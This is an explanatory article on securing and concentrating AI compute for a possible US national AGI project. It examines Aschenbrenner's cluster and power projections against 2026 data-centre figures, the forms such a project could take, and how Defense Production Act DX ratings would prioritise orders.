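# Securing and concentrating compute in plans for a national AGI project

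## What compute is and what a national AGI project would do with it

A national AGI project is a government-led effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The best-known proposals are American and date from 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, one of his *Situational Awareness* essays, that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In November 2024, a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

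Plans for a national AGI project treat compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems, as a strategic asset. Specialised chips in data centres supply it. The plans assume that a side with a large enough compute lead, held for long enough, will reach AGI first. The compute lead is the ratio of one side's usable compute to a rival's. Whether the assumption is sound depends heavily on what the chips are used for.

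### From chips to a working model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and compute. People with the skill to combine them are a fourth input, but are harder to count. Compute comes from AI chips, which are processors that do enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. A developer puts the chips in servers, often eight to a server, and links the servers with high-speed cables to form a cluster. A cluster is a large set of AI chips that work together on one task, usually in one data centre or campus. The chips sit close together because they exchange intermediate results throughout training, and distance slows the exchange. A large cluster fills a building the size of several football fields and needs its own arrangements for power and cooling.

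A neural network is a fixed pattern of calculations containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. In rough outline, the cluster trains the network by running text through it. The network predicts the next word, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats across trillions of words, for weeks or months. The result is a file of trained weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model without having paid for the training run.

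Developers then train the model further to make it useful, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues wrote that this stage typically takes much less compute than the main run. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a shift since then towards using more compute after the main run. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps, need more compute for this later training. They also need more each time they answer, because they generate long stretches of intermediate text first.

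Inference means running a finished model. One copy of a frontier model (a model at the leading edge of capability) may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service needs thousands. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload. That figure is old, and a cloud company's customers differ from a frontier laboratory, so it is a poor guide to how such a laboratory divides its chips today. It does show why a country's total stock of chips is not a measure of its largest possible training run. Most of those chips are already answering users or running researchers' experiments, and a project that wanted all of them for one run would have to stop that work.

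### FLOP, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, and the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can do per second. Nvidia's H100, which most estimates use as their reference chip, does about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training.

Take 200,000 H100s and run them for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds. No cluster sustains its full rated speed, since chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, assume that a run achieves 40% of it. Then:

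$$200{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \times 0.4 \approx 6.9 \times 10^{26} \text{ FLOP}$$

The estimate above can be checked against Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. xAI had a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia chips when it trained the model, and Egan gives Epoch's estimate of the training compute as about $6.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, the most for any model up to then. The two estimates agree more closely than the method justifies, because the run may not have lasted 100 days or used every chip, but the order of magnitude is right. Estimates can also differ by a factor of two depending on the number format, since chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and Berg and Ho's projections assume that speed.

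Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s each chip would replace. A newer chip that does the work of two and a half H100s counts as 2.5. The unit is slightly crude because chips also differ in memory and in how quickly they pass data to neighbouring chips, so two countries with the same count may not be able to train equally large models.

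Another way to measure a cluster's size is by the power it draws, which is often the only measure visible from outside. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The servers for the 200,000 chips in the example would need about 255 megawatts, or about 280 with the extra 10% that Berg and Ho allow for cooling and other overhead. On the same assumptions, a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) is enough for roughly 700,000 H100s. New York City draws 5.7 gigawatts on average. Berg and Ho also assume that AI hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year, so a gigawatt powers more computation on new chips than on old ones. This makes it hard to estimate a site's compute from its power rating without knowing which chips it uses.

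Governments get involved because keeping up with the growth in AI compute requires fast-rising spending. According to data in Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable AI models has doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computation a dollar buys has doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers have made up the difference by buying more chips. At those rates, staying on the trend requires spending about three times as much each year, unless developers let training runs take longer.

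### Capping compute and building it

Chips are a convenient target for policy because they are physical and few companies can make the best ones. An inspector can find a large cluster and count its chips, and the owner can refuse access by cutting the power. Nobody can do the same with an algorithm after it is published, or with a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded. Governments can use this control over chips for opposite purposes.

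One purpose is to slow AI down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. It would also forbid anyone to gather more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. By the arithmetic above, 16 H100s at 40% of full speed would take about 18 days to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and nearly five years to reach $10^{24}$. The 200,000-chip cluster would pass $10^{24}$ in under four hours.

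Sastry and colleagues discuss milder limits on compute, including a quota on annual chip production and a compute reserve, in which a government buys most or all of the leading chips at market price and then sells or leases them at a pace it chooses. The government could use the reserve to ration chips or to give them all to one large project.

In a national AGI project, by contrast, a government builds as much compute as it can and guards it in order to lead. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for an internationally enforced halt and consider a racing US project very dangerous. Yet they point out that a halt and a national project would need many of the same measures, such as export controls on chips and protection of model weights and research secrets. Support for chip controls is therefore weak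 evidence of which strategy someone favours. A single centralised project might also be easier to stop later, since there would be fewer developers to coordinate.

### Five demands

Plans for a national project combine five demands, in varying proportions: build compute, consolidate it, keep it onshore, secure it, and deny it to rivals. Building raises a country's total compute, and denial limits its rivals' totals. Consolidation doesn't change the total but increases the share that one training run can use. Onshoring and security are meant to keep the country from losing its lead once the compute is built.

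Building compute requires chips, data centres and power plants, which money alone cannot produce quickly. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that even companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waited months or years for large chip orders. Chip supply depends heavily on two companies. Egan puts Nvidia at about 90% of the market for data-centre AI processors, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The Defense Production Act, a US law, lets the Department of Defense place orders that suppliers must fill before anyone else's. Even a funded project, however, cannot train models until its chips are installed in a building with electricity.

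Consolidation means giving one project the use of several companies' chips. Unlike software, which any number of people can use at once, a chip has limited throughput, so whatever capacity the project takes is lost to other users. Owning the chips is also not quite enough. A single training run works best on chips with fast links between them, so a dozen clusters scattered across the country are less useful for that run than one cluster with the same total number of chips, although methods for spreading a run over many sites may narrow the gap.

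The case for onshoring, which means keeping clusters (or the factories that supply them) in the country or its close allies, rests on who can cut off access to the compute. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, Heim, a compute policy researcher, observed that a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a government has a much harder time controlling a chip that has left the country. A country that rents its compute abroad is vulnerable for the same reason, since its host can raise the price, spy on the work or close the site. Egan proposes keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while American companies sell less powerful capacity to the rest of the world.

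Security has to protect both the computing cluster and the model weights. An attacker can damage the cluster, its power supply or its cooling to stop a project, or copy the weights to catch up with it. Copying leaves everything running, so the owner may never notice. Since the weights have to be present on the machines that train and run them, guarding them means controlling those machines, the network around them and the people who can log in. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the consultancy Gladstone AI, claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. A public document can hardly prove this, but the claim helps to explain why security ranks so high in these plans.

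Denial uses export controls to keep AI chips, and the tools to make them, from a rival. The United States began restricting such sales to China in October 2022. Denial also gives some protection if security fails, because a thief who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. A few dozen chips could run a copy, but deploying the model across an economy or an army, or training its successor, would take thousands. The value of this protection depends on how much harm a handful of copies could do.

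### What form a project could take

People often mean different things by "national project". Berg and Ho define it as a project that the US government starts, that pools private compute, and that receives investment equal to a share of national output similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project (0.4%) or the Apollo programme (0.8%). Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, define it by control. The government must decide whether and when development of the model starts and stops, and it must acquire the finished model and decide on its use. This definition is demanding enough to exclude a project in which the president received daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but the government never took possession of the model.

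They gave the definition to six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, and asked how likely such a project is to build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming someone in the United States builds one by 2035. The average answer was 34%, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11 to 61%. Participants barely changed their estimates after discussion, which suggests that they had little shared evidence to argue from. The organisers' historical data was not much help either, because the government had led 78% of the American megaprojects they coded but only 23% of past AI developments.

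The loosest form is procurement. A company keeps its chips and staff, and the government is a customer, as it is for Boeing or Lockheed Martin. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes calls for multiyear, government-backed contracts with leading AI companies. Contracts can pay for construction and impose security rules, but they don't pool companies' resources unless several companies join the same effort. The workshop gave 9% to a single contractor under enough government direction to meet the definition, and 3% to a company that the government legally compels to do the work.

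In a joint venture, AI laboratories, cloud companies and the government jointly run a project that directs the use of the chips, while the companies still own them. In a merged laboratory, the research teams combine. *Situational Awareness* expects something between the two, with companies agreeing more or less "voluntarily" to join. Anderson-Samways and Delaney count both arrangements as a government-led consortium. Their participants thought this form the most likely, at 14%, on the reasoning that Washington would want private talent and would rather not coerce it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a tighter arrangement, in which the US government brings AGI development under its direct control.

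State ownership ranges from minority stakes to the government taking over a company partway through the work or building the system in its own laboratory. The workshop gave each of the last two options 4%. So far, the US government has bought only minority stakes. It took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and Trump has since said that he considered a stake in Nvidia, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*. In June 2026, Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* reported Trump's interest in part-ownership of AI companies. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a 5% government holding in each leading company.

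A 5% shareholder shares in the profits but cannot start or stop a training run, move a cluster or pool one company's chips with another's, so holdings of this size would not meet any of the five demands by themselves. Full nationalisation would meet all five, but Sen reports in *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?* that Trump ruled it out for the leading AI companies in October 2026. The article is syndicated, and its publisher acknowledges using AI tools to produce part of it.

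## Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster and government project

Two of the *Situational Awareness* essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024 deal with compute. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he estimates how big the largest training clusters would be by 2030 and whether the United States could find the power and chips for them. In *The Project*, he predicts that the government will take charge of AGI development before then. The cluster essay is mostly arithmetic that a reader can check, and by late 2026 there is enough data to test its projections for the early years.

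### From GPT-4 to 100 gigawatts

Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. That is a factor of about 3.2 ($10^{0.5}$) each year, or ten every two years. He started from the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, and extended the trend to 2030. All the figures are rough.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
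|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | The Hoover Dam or a large reactor |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | A small or medium US state |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | Over 20% of US electricity production |

Aschenbrenner based the 2022 row on public estimates that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s, the chip Nvidia sold before the H100, to train GPT-4. An H100 does the work of two to three A100s, which gives about 10,000 H100-equivalents. He estimated the cost at $25,000 per H100, then doubled it because chips make up only about half the price of a cluster. The often-cited $100 million for GPT-4 covers only the rent on the chips during that run. Aschenbrenner counts the cost of building the cluster, since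 nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months, and a developer also needs it for experiments and failed runs.

At $50,000 per H100-equivalent, the 2030 cluster would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows by about 35% a year. From 2024 to 2030, that growth would cut the price by a factor of six, to roughly $0.8 trillion, though new power plants would add to that cost.

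The power column assumes that an H100-equivalent needs 1 kilowatt in every year of the table. Aschenbrenner cited an estimate of 1.4 kilowatts for an H100 with its share of cooling, networking and storage, but chose 1 as a round number. A 100-gigawatt cluster running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, compared with total annual US electricity production of about 4,250 terawatt-hours.

Aschenbrenner thought it "pretty likely" that a cluster costing $100 billion or less would be enough for AGI. He thought the trillion-dollar cluster would train and run superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans), or AGI if it proved harder than expected. A private company is already well on the way to spending the smaller sum. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page on the Memphis data centre of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), projects a capital cost of $58 billion by early 2027. His own numbers therefore make the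 cost of reaching AGI a weak reason for a government project, and he relies mainly on other reasons.

### The table against the clusters of 2026

Epoch AI estimates the size of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. The comparison below is between its figures and Aschenbrenner's. Epoch's power figures cover only the computing equipment. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%.

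| Year | Aschenbrenner's largest cluster | Epoch: most compute at one site | Epoch: most power at one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 100 MW | 100,000 (Colossus 1) | 237 MW (Google Papillion) |
| 2026 | 1 million, 1 GW | 1.48 million (Colossus 2) | 1.25 GW (Colossus 2) |
| 2028 | 10 million, 10 GW | 3.7 million, planned (Meta Hyperion) | 2.26 GW, planned (Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin) |

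The 2026 row has proved very accurate. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 has the most power and the most compute. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is second by power, with 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas draws less power, at 824 megawatts, but has more compute, at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, because its chips are more efficient. The ranking changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, still ranked New Carlisle first and put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Epoch also expects about one in five of its power estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4, so the general size of these sites is more reliable than their order.

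The costs are also in Aschenbrenner's range. Epoch AI estimates the cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion when it had 946 megawatts, and *AI data centers updates*, its log of changes to its estimates, gives $39.3 billion for New Carlisle.

Aschenbrenner's projected growth rate has also been close to the actual rate so far. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. The estimate rests on only ten records, and when Epoch added plausible random errors to the data, most of the fitted rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. If growth continued at 3.3-fold a year, a site would reach 10 million H100-equivalents around mid-2028.

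Companies' plans fall well short of that. Epoch expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Plans can also shrink. In October 2026, Epoch cut its projection for a site in Cedar Rapids from 3.67 million H100-equivalents to 2.25 million. Uptime Institute, in *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), expects developers to build only half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts, and only half of those to reach their planned capacity. Those fractions are probably too low for the sites on Epoch's list, because Epoch adds a site only once construction has started.

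Power is further behind. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. If that pace continues from 1.25 gigawatts in late 2026, the record would reach 10 gigawatts in mid-2029 and 100 gigawatts in early 2032. An earlier Epoch summary, which Human Progress quotes, found that power was doubling once a year and projected 9 gigawatts for the largest system in 2030.

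Much of the gap comes from assuming a fixed 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kilowatts before cooling, so the assumption was good for 2026. Epoch's projections for Hyperion imply about 0.44 kilowatts. At that efficiency, 100 million H100-equivalents would need 44 gigawatts plus cooling. Aschenbrenner expected that if chips became unexpectedly efficient, developers would use the same power and get more compute. The plans for 2028 don't support this, since the largest site would draw about a quarter of his 10 gigawatts.

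The largest cluster working on a single model may be smaller than the table suggests, because developers can share a data centre. SpaceXAI, for example, shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. But a developer could link several campuses into a larger cluster. Epoch calls this uncommon, though developers have done it below the frontier. Aschenbrenner named it as a key uncertainty because power is easier to find in a hundred places than in one. Even with linked campuses, a 10-gigawatt cluster today would need about half the capacity of all 99 data centres that Epoch tracks.

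### Gas for a 100-gigawatt cluster

Aschenbrenner thought power would probably be the biggest constraint on supply. US electricity generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade, and long-term contracts tied up most of what existed. He proposed natural gas, citing the Marcellus and Utica shale around Pennsylvania, which produced about 36 billion cubic feet a day. That gas would yield just under 150 gigawatts in simple generators, or 250 gigawatts in combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat to make more electricity.

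Aschenbrenner estimated that a 100-gigawatt cluster would need about 1,200 new gas wells, each producing around 0.01 billion cubic feet a day. One rig drills roughly three wells a month, so 40 rigs could drill them all in ten months. The Marcellus had 40 rigs at work then and about 80 in 2019, so he thought the region could add 40 more. Combined-cycle power plants would cost just under $1,000 per kilowatt, or about $100 billion for 100 gigawatts, and could be built in about two years.

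The well count is on the low side. If 36 billion cubic feet a day yields 250 gigawatts, then 100 gigawatts takes:

$$36 \times \frac{100}{250} = 14.4 \text{ billion cubic feet a day}$$

At 0.01 billion cubic feet of gas per day per well, combined-cycle plants would need 1,440 wells and simple generators would need 2,400. Aschenbrenner's figure is right only if the plants are combined-cycle and each well produces slightly more than his rounded number.

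A footnote on upkeep seems to contain a larger error. Aschenbrenner says that two new wells a month, each producing 20 billion cubic feet over its lifetime, would replace the gas the cluster burned. But the cluster would burn 14.4 billion cubic feet a day, or more than 430 billion a month, which is about 22 wells' worth. Two wells a month would be enough for a 10-gigawatt cluster. Neither error changes the conclusion, since seven or eight rigs could drill 22 wells a month and there is enough gas in the ground.

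The turbines are the weaker step in Aschenbrenner's argument. He concedes that building enough of them "wouldn't be trivial". His cost per kilowatt is a price from ordinary times, and an order for enough turbines to generate the equivalent of a fifth of US electricity output would probably raise it. Even at triple the price, the plants would add only about $200 billion to a trillion-dollar cluster. Late delivery would do more damage, because chips lose value while they sit idle without electricity.

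### The "self-made" obstacles

Aschenbrenner called the barriers to building in the United States "entirely self-made", because the natural gas was available and the plants were affordable. He blamed climate commitments by the government and the large technology companies for ruling out gas, the quickest fuel. He also blamed permits, utility regulation, federal rules on transmission lines and environmental reviews, which could stretch a project of a few years to a decade or more. He wanted exemptions from environmental review, federal power to override utility rules, and federal help with land and rights of way. If the country wouldn't use gas, he thought the same deregulation would at least allow very large solar, battery, geothermal and small-reactor projects. Without deregulation, he feared developers would build their clusters in the Gulf.

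Later events partly support Aschenbrenner. To power Colossus 2 quickly, xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI thinks it may have done so to get faster approval. Permits seem to affect where companies build, although xAI found a way round them. The New Carlisle site was also built quickly. According to Neon Vagabond's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, it was corn and soybean farms in early 2024, and its first seven buildings were soon drawing about 525 megawatts. The five largest data centres on Epoch's list are all in the United States. These examples don't establish whether existing rules would allow a 10-gigawatt site.

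"Self-made" is also too strong by his own account. Turbines and memory chips take time to manufacture under any set of laws, and some of the rules protect people who live near the plants or pay the electricity bills. Aschenbrenner says he would prefer clean energy too but thinks national security matters more, which is a judgement about priorities that calculations about gas wells can't settle.

### Enough chips?

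Aschenbrenner expected chips to be a smaller constraint than power. He estimated that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, could produce about 400,000 leading-edge wafers a month. Each wafer, a disc of silicon that is cut into chips, yields about 35 H100s. The 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents he expected for 2024 would therefore require 150,000 to 300,000 wafers, roughly 3 to 10% of a year's output, depending on which production lines count as leading-edge.

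By the same method, the 2030 cluster would need 2.9 million wafers (100 million divided by 35), close to everything TSMC could make in a year on its two newest processes. Other customers also want those wafers, and phones alone took close to half of leading-edge chips. Aschenbrenner estimated that total AI demand, which would be larger still, would take about a quarter of TSMC's 2024 capacity in 2026, all of it in 2028 and four times that capacity in 2030.

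TSMC would have to build new factories for that. A very large one costs about $20 billion and starts 100,000 wafers a month. Four times the 2024 capacity is 1.6 million wafers a month, or 16 such factories in all. Aschenbrenner wrote that TSMC would need dozens, which is more than his own estimate implies, and that the total cost, including memory and packaging, could exceed $1 trillion. In the near term, he expected packaging (which connects processors to memory) and high-bandwidth memory to limit production more than the processors would. He also worried that TSMC didn't believe the growth would happen and would not try to meet it.

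### Data centres before chip factories

Aschenbrenner puts data centres ahead of chip factories for onshoring, despite the heavy dependence on one Taiwanese company for chips. He argues that making chips abroad is like having uranium deposits abroad, whereas putting the AGI data centre abroad is like building and storing the nuclear weapons there. Unlike a chip factory, a data centre holds the model's weights, so a host government could copy them or seize the building and run the model itself. He also thought factory projects in the United States had gone badly, and preferred to build them in Japan and South Korea, where construction seemed to work better.

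The comparison holds for theft. Nobody can take back stolen weights, while a country that loses its chip supplier keeps the chips it has already installed and would go on training models with them for years.

The comparison is weaker for supply. Many countries have uranium, and a buyer can stockpile it, but no other company could quickly replace TSMC's output of the most advanced chips. Stockpiled chips also become outdated quickly when each generation is much better than the last. The growth Aschenbrenner projects makes the dependence worse, because his table has the largest cluster growing tenfold every two years. If a blockade or war cut off Taiwan's chips in 2026, a project that could only keep its existing cluster would have a tenth of the compute he expected it to need in 2028. He describes American factories as insurance against a crisis over Taiwan, but he doesn't estimate what that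 insurance would be worth.

His ranking therefore depends on how soon AGI arrives. He expected the decisive period to begin in 2027 or 2028, and a factory begun in 2024 would probably have added little by then. On that schedule, it makes sense to guard the chips already delivered. If AGI took until the mid-2030s, the United States would have to replace its chips several times, and the location of the factories would matter about as much as the location of the clusters. Factories in Japan and South Korea would reduce the dependence on Taiwan, but only if someone started building them well before a crisis.

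### The project he foresees

In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects the US government to act late and then suddenly. He compares this to March 2020, when Congress went within weeks from near-indifference about Covid to appropriating more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb project followed a similar course. An advisory committee on uranium formed after Einstein's 1939 letter, but the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner thinks the trigger for AI might be a frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated the laboratories.

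Aschenbrenner expected the government project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less "voluntarily", as they had made "voluntary" safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Cloud companies, laboratories and the government might form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and the project would build the trillion-dollar cluster at record speed.

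Private companies would keep a large role. Aschenbrenner describes his version as "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since contractors make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one. He also suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, since Congress knew nothing of the Manhattan Project. He wants a close alliance with Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members, modeled on the secret wartime agreement in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Together, these allies would control the whole chip supply chain. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

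Aschenbrenner wanted the project to "use every GPU we can find", but merging the laboratories alone would bring together researchers and trade secrets more than chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. It estimates OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, while chip companies had sold about 20 million worldwide through 2025. The project would need cloud companies and their other customers to give up capacity, which is presumably why his joint venture includes the cloud providers.

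The forum post *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* questions whether concentrating so much compute is worthwhile. It argues that holding most of the compute gives less of an advantage if AI becomes cheap and many countries have it. But it concedes that the most capable models remain proprietary. That is enough for Aschenbrenner's case, provided that the gap between the best models and the rest is large enough to decide a military contest.

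### Where the forecast becomes advice

Aschenbrenner says the project is inevitable whether or not it turns out well, and he calls this main claim "not normative, but descriptive". But his essay also calls the project the only sane option. His reasons are mostly about control and safety. He argues that start-ups can't protect superintelligence from Chinese intelligence, that no chief executive should command a weapon more powerful than the nuclear arsenal, and that competing companies can't agree to slow down when a model looks dangerous. He adds that if a project is inevitable, "earlier seems better", because officials would need a couple of years to improve security and build a merged laboratory.

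The advice to start early depends on the forecast that a project is inevitable. Someone who doubts that forecast might object that an early start could create a project that would otherwise never have existed. In his essay on clusters, Aschenbrenner goes further. He lists rules to scrap and insists that companies build in the United States or close democratic allies.

Critics have read the whole series as advocacy. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, contrasts Aschenbrenner's professed faith in the private sector with what Dubach describes as a call for the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. That description is overstated, because Aschenbrenner says the project might but need not look like literal nationalisation, and the form he thinks more likely leaves the companies in private hands. Still, he argues for a project as well as predicting one.

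### The political forecasts so far

By early December 2026, Aschenbrenner's central political forecasts had not come true. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions for chips and power, no team had moved to a secure site, and the democracies had not pooled their work on superintelligence. The largest clusters belong to private companies, and companies that share chips, as at Colossus 2, do so by commercial agreement. His forecasts run to 2028, so they could still come true.

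The nearest thing to a project is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in October 2026 and put under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). Clayton's appointment fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that the national security agencies would step in, but the Force's work does not. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, describes its task as coordinating federal efforts to keep America ahead in superintelligence, and Fortune lists consumer groups, religious organisations and infrastructure operators among those it will consult. Such coordination would not meet Anderson-Samways and Delaney's definition of a national project, which requires the government to control development and acquire the model.

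Aschenbrenner also expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, as officials became frightened. Many AI executives and researchers have voiced such fears, but iDNES.cz reports that Trump doesn't share them and says nobody can put the brakes on AI. Companies have made commitments to the White House on oversight of their own work. They are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee is to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027.

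## The 2024 congressional commission's proposal and the federal programmes that followed

Five months after Aschenbrenner published his forecast, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024). All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

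### What the commission asked for

The commission proposed two specific actions. First, Congress would give the executive branch money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually provides money one year at a time, so a longer commitment would make it easier for a company to borrow for a data centre that takes years to build and pay off. Second, the secretary of defense would give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two priority levels for defence orders.

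The recommendation doesn't specify a budget, a schedule, a cluster size, an agency to run the programme or who would own the finished model. It also doesn't mention protecting model weights, although the commission separately recommends more staff and money to enforce export controls. Its definition of AGI includes two different thresholds, being as good as people in every cognitive domain and surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task. A contract to deliver AGI would need to specify which of these counts as success.

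Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who put the idea forward, told Axios (2025) that he expected the government to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had both been contracts with industry. Contractors did much of the work on the atomic bomb, but the army directed them and the government owned the main plants. Kuiken's version includes the contracts but not the government ownership, so it is closer to ordinary defence procurement than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests.

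### How a DX rating moves an order up the queue

The DX rating is the more concrete of the two actions. It is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules the Department of Commerce uses to apply the Defense Production Act to industrial goods and services. The steps below come from *Introduction to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2024), a training guide by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs the system.

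An official must first determine in writing that a programme is necessary or appropriate for national defence. The secretary of defense decides this for military programmes, the secretary of energy for energy production, and the secretary of homeland security for most others. A buyer working for an approved programme then places a rated order. The order must include a priority rating, a signature, a statement certifying that it is for national defence, and a specific delivery date, not "as soon as possible".

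Rated orders are either DO or DX. DO orders take priority over ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders take priority over both. DO ratings are routine. The Department of Defense rates about 400,000 contracts a year, and its contractors pass the ratings on in roughly as many orders to their own suppliers. Only the secretary of defense or the deputy secretary can approve a DX rating, and NDIA, the defence industry's trade association, says that very few programmes have one.

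A company in the United States must accept a rated order for anything it normally supplies, and it can't charge extra. It has 10 working days to answer a DX order. If it can't meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can meet, and it can't use existing commercial or DO orders as an excuse.

The company then fits the order into its schedule, moving other work only where there is a conflict. Suppose a factory has a DO order due on 3 June and receives a DX order due on 15 July. If it can't fill both on time, the DX order comes first despite its later date. The factory must also put the same rating on its own orders to American suppliers for the parts it needs, and those suppliers must do the same. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A company that follows them has legal protection against customers whose orders it delays,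 if the rated order was complete, according to the Department of Commerce's *Processing Defense Priorities and Allocation System (DPAS) Rated Orders* (2025).

Suppose a factory builds ten large transformers a month and has sold all its output for the next 30 months. An AGI project then places a DX order for 20 transformers, due in six months. The factory builds them in months five and six, which delays every other order due from month five onwards by two months. The project gets its transformers about two years sooner than it would have without the rating, but the factory still builds only ten a month.

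The same would happen with gas turbines. If the customer who loses a place in the queue was going to power another data centre, the rating only moves compute from one site to another. That might still be worthwhile for a single project, because it needs its own cluster running early more than it needs the country's total compute to rise.

### What the rating can't reach

A DX rating binds only suppliers located in the United States, whoever owns them. Nvidia would have to put the project ahead of its other customers, and TSMC's factories in Arizona would have to honour rated orders too. The rating wouldn't bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan or the memory makers in South Korea, so it could give the project a larger share of the chips Nvidia receives but couldn't make Nvidia's foreign suppliers produce more.

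Rated orders are also poorly suited to expanding domestic production. Without specific permission, a company can't use one to buy production equipment or enlarge its plant. The transformer factory could use the project's rating to get steel for the 20 transformers, but not machines for a second production line. Officials can grant that permission, and would have to if the aim were to build more compute rather than redistribute it. Some of the Defense Production Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them, so a project lasting many years would depend on repeated renewals. When the bureau wrote its guide, the Act was due to expire in 2025.

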